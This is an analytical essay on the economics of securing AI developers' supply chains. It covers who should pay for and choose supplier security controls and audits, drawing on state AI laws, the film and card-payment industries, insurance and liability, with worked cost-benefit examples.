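| New York RAISE Act | Developers | No explicit duty to check suppliers | No required audit | Enforcement starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois act | Developers | Contractors, through the developer's internal controls | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

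### How contracts pass the duty on

A flow-down clause can bind firms that the law does not cover. For example, a developer might require its labelling firm to report breaches within 24 hours, limit who can open the developer's files and accept an outside assessment. The same terms would then apply to the company that hosts those files.

The duty often weakens as it passes down the supply chain. If each firm has an 80% chance of both passing the clause on and checking that the next firm follows it, the chance that the clause still works three firms away from the developer is only 51%. The developer usually has no contract with that third firm, so it may not be able to enforce the clause.

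European firms have already found that such duties increase paperwork. McDermott's *New EU cybersecurity package* reports that the Commission recognises that supplier questionnaires under NIS2 are burdensome and inconsistent. The proposed amendments include guidelines on what operators may ask. According to the European Parliament's summary, one aim is to stop operators from unduly passing duties on to firms outside the directive. This would protect small suppliers from excessive demands, but it might make it harder to impose security duties on a small firm that holds something valuable.

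Standard clauses also work badly for some suppliers. A commentary in SC Media argues that contracts with AI evaluators should cover the test environment as well as the individual job. The evaluator would keep a dated record of the configuration used in each run. If it later found a serious defect in that configuration, even during another customer's test, it would have to warn every affected customer. The proposal responds to this year's failures in test environments, including the one at Irregular.

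A flow-down clause makes the supplier responsible for a control but rarely specifies who pays for it. Unless the developer agrees to a higher price or a separate payment, the supplier bears the cost.

### Private and social benefit

A supplier that thinks only of its own costs will pay for a control if

c < Δp × ℓ

Here c is the yearly cost of the control, Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of a breach, and ℓ is what the supplier itself would lose in a breach. Other people may also lose money or be harmed. If L is their total loss, the control is worth having when

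c < Δp × (ℓ + L)

Suppose a control costs $100,000 and lowers the probability of a breach by 2 percentage points. A breach would cost the supplier $2 million and everyone else $50 million. The control is worth $40,000 to the supplier, so the supplier won't buy it. But it is worth $1.04 million to the supplier and everyone else combined, more than ten times its cost.

The large gap matters because nobody knows Δp accurately. The supplier would need a reduction of more than 5 percentage points to justify the cost, but a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough if everyone's losses were counted. If the reduction is 2 points, the control is worthwhile overall as long as the loss to others is above $3 million.

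IAPS argues that private firms are likely to spend too little on securing AI data centres because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, which can extend to national security and to competitors.

Verification has a similar problem. Unless it has made an honest mistake, a supplier already knows whether it has a control, so most of the benefit of a check goes to the developer. Suppose one supplier in four would skip the control in the example if nobody checked. A check that made every supplier adopt it would be worth an average of $235,000 per supplier, after subtracting the cost of the control. That is more than twice the US defence department's estimate of what an outside assessment costs a small firm.

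### When one supplier's security depends on another's

A supplier may also spend less on security because other firms can undo its efforts. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airlines that transfer bags to one another as one example. An airline can screen every bag it accepts from its own passengers and still load a bomb that another airline failed to find. AI suppliers are similarly connected through software packages, such as the one that led to the breach at Mercor.

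Suppose 11 suppliers have connected systems, and a breach costs any one of them $2 million. A control costs each firm $100,000 and removes a 6% chance of a direct break-in. It does not stop a breach that arrives through another supplier, and each unprotected supplier has a 5% chance of passing one on to any given firm. If k of the other suppliers are unprotected, the control is worth

0.06 × $2 million × 0.95^k

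The last term is the chance that no breach comes from another supplier. If one does, the firm loses the $2 million anyway, so its own control saves it nothing.

| Unprotected suppliers among the other ten | Value of the control to one supplier |
|---|---|
| 10 | $72,000 |
| 4 | $98,000 |
| 3 | $103,000 |
| 0 | $120,000 |

If none of the 11 firms has the control, none wants to be the first to buy it. But if a developer pays for seven of them to have it, each of the remaining four is exposed to only three other unprotected firms and gains by buying the control itself. Once all 11 have it, each gains more from the control than it spends on it, so the developer can stop paying. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping.

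The model assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once. An aircraft can be destroyed only once, but a second thief who copies the same dataset may sell it to a different buyer and cause new harm. If each theft causes a separate loss, the control is worth $120,000 whether or not other suppliers adopt it, so one firm's investment gives the others no added reason to invest. The basic model also treats attacks as random, while a real thief may move on to the weakest supplier. Nobody seems to have measured the chance that a breach spreads from one AI supplier to another. The model is a good reason to find out which suppliers can endanger the others and help those first, but it isn't enough to determine how large a subsidy should be.

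### If the supplier pays

A supplier knows its own systems and can often find the cheapest way to protect them, and it has a reason to look if it is the one paying. It can also use one certificate to win several customers, and add the cost to its prices so that the people who want the service pay for its protection. Customers sometimes leave over security. In a small survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of participants' organisations had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

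The fixed cost of an assessment burdens small suppliers most, and some may leave the market to larger rivals. Many customers also can't tell a good certificate from a poor one, so a supplier that pays for its own assessment may choose the cheapest auditor and the narrowest scope.

If all suppliers face the same requirement, they can raise prices to cover the cost. But a large firm needs a much smaller increase, so it can undercut a small rival. It is therefore reasonable for a large compute provider to pay for verification, while a small specialist may need help even when everyone follows the same rules.

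### If the developer pays

The developer chooses what to send to each supplier and often has the most to lose. If it also pays for verification, it has to weigh the cost of protecting its files at a supplier against sending fewer of them. It has less reason to do this if it can demand unlimited security at someone else's expense.

If $20 million of the $50 million loss in the earlier example would fall on the developer, the control is worth $400,000 to the developer. The supplier could contribute the $40,000 that the control is worth to it, and the developer would gain by paying the remaining $60,000. They need only a contract and a way to check that the control exists, and can make this bargain without a government or a new institution.

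The bargain is harder to reach when several developers share the supplier. If five developers would each lose $2.5 million, the control is worth $50,000 to each of them and $250,000 to the five together. None would pay the missing $60,000 alone, and each may wait for another to pay. A supplier may also delay ordinary improvements in the hope that a customer will fund them.

A developer can limit the second problem by paying only for controls beyond the common baseline and withholding part of the payment until an assessor confirms that those controls work. Waiting for others to pay is a problem that developers have to solve together.

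### If an industry pool pays

Developers could pool their money to assess each supplier once and share the result. If five developers use the same 200 suppliers and each assessment costs about $35,000 a year, the pool would cost $7 million a year, or $1.4 million per developer. If each developer assessed every supplier separately, the total would be $35 million.

Film studios have a similar problem because they send unreleased films to small firms for effects, sound and dubbing. In 2017 extortionists released unaired episodes of Netflix's *Orange Is the New Black* after breaking into Larson Studios, a family-run audio company. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, now runs the Trusted Partner Network. A vendor answers one questionnaire based on the association's security guidelines and can hire an approved assessor to check its answers. Participating studios can read the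 same results, and each decides whether to use the vendor.

In 2006 five payment card companies founded a council to maintain one security standard for businesses that handle card data and to approve assessors. The largest merchants need a formal yearly assessment, while many smaller ones assess themselves. Card companies can fine a bank whose merchants break the rules, and the bank can usually recover the money from the merchant under their contract.

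In both industries, the assessed firm normally pays, so these schemes are good precedents for sharing standards and results but weak ones for sharing the cost of assessment.

Rival AI developers may also be reluctant to reveal which suppliers they use, and they could break competition law if they jointly refuse to hire a firm. If a shared assessment misses a weakness, every developer that relies on it may miss it too. The American retailer Target passed a card security assessment in September 2013. By the end of the year, thieves who got in with a refrigeration contractor's login had stolen about 40 million card numbers.

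The film scheme's approach reduces the first two problems. An independent body can keep the supplier list confidential and share the facts about each supplier, while developers make their own hiring decisions. Each developer can then spend some of the money it saves on checking risks specific to its own work. Developers outside the pool would still benefit from safer suppliers without paying, but the pool could refuse to show them the reports.

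### If the state pays

If stolen weights helped a hostile state, much of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. In the earlier example, the supplier and the developer together gain $440,000 from the control. They would pay $100,000 for it but not $700,000, even though it would still be worth $1.04 million to everyone combined. Public money could make up the difference. Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than companies can.

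IAPS recommends public funding for research into defences against state attackers, including ways to protect AI chips from attacks that read their electrical signals. Many data centres could use the results, so a single company has little reason to pay the whole cost.

Subsidising ordinary audits is harder to justify. Taxpayers would pay for routine security at the suppliers of some of the world's richest companies, and some of the money would replace what those companies would have spent anyway. Public programmes can also stop suddenly. The Pentagon, for example, suspended the second phase of CMMC for defence contractors.

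The state can avoid much of this expense by organising the work and charging developers for it. New York's law makes large developers pay proportional shares of the cost of administering its rules. Illinois will also charge them fees, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's charge pays for oversight of developers, not audits of their suppliers, but legislators could fund supplier assessments the same way. Taxpayers would then pay only for the research, vetting and help for small firms that the market does not provide.

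### If insurers and courts shift the cost

Insurers can charge less to suppliers with good controls. Courts can make a careless supplier pay for the harm it causes, which increases its own loss ℓ. In the example, the supplier would buy the control once its expected loss in a breach rose from $2 million to more than $5 million, and no official would have to decide which controls it needs.

The lawsuits against Mercor show how this pressure can arise. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, a machine-written summary from April 2026, reports at least seven class actions. The plaintiffs allege that the company improperly collected and shared workers' data and monitored them. Some of these allegations concern Mercor's ordinary practices more than its security. They also concern harm to workers, so a payment to the freelancers would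 give Mercor a reason to protect their personal details, but not necessarily a developer's grading instructions.

A developer could sue a supplier for breach of contract, but commercial contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees. With a $100,000 contract, liability capped this way would add only $2,000 to the control's value for the supplier. Even without a cap, a firm with $3 million in assets can't cover a $50 million loss. Mercor, valued at $10 billion in the OECD summary, is different. The New York and Illinois laws do not let private victims sue for violations, so victims have to rely on other laws.

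Compulsory insurance could help with small suppliers. If a developer required each one to carry $5 million of cover, the insurer would have a strong reason to check the supplier's controls. But cyber policies commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, and a theft that nobody notices leads to no claim or lawsuit. Liability is therefore more useful against ransomware and leaks of personal data than against undetected copying of weights.

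### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor's independence depends on who can hire and replace it as well as on who pays its fee.

| Arrangement | Who pays the auditor | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Usually the supplier | Usually the supplier |
| Film industry scheme | The vendor | The vendor, from an approved list |
| Card security, for a large merchant | The merchant | The merchant, from an approved list |
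| Illinois act | The developer under audit | The developer under audit |
| Gujarat trial | A central pool | The researchers, at random |

The Illinois act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. These rules help, but the developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor the following year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the act's most significant departure from the California and New York laws, so other states may treat it as a model. They could improve on it by not letting developers choose their own auditors.

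If a developer chooses and pays its supplier's auditor, the supplier can no longer pick a lenient one. But the developer may also want the supplier to pass. If its only compute provider fails the audit, the developer may have to delay a training run or explain to regulators why it kept using that provider. An auditor who wants more work from the developer therefore has a reason to be lenient.

A supplier can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. It could pay a fixed fee to a certification scheme, which would assign a qualified auditor with no ties to the supplier or its customers. The supplier could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but it could not reject one for being strict. For a small supplier, the developer or an industry pool could pay the same fee. Since the Gujarat trial changed how auditors were paid and how they were chosen at the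 same time, a new scheme would do well to change both.
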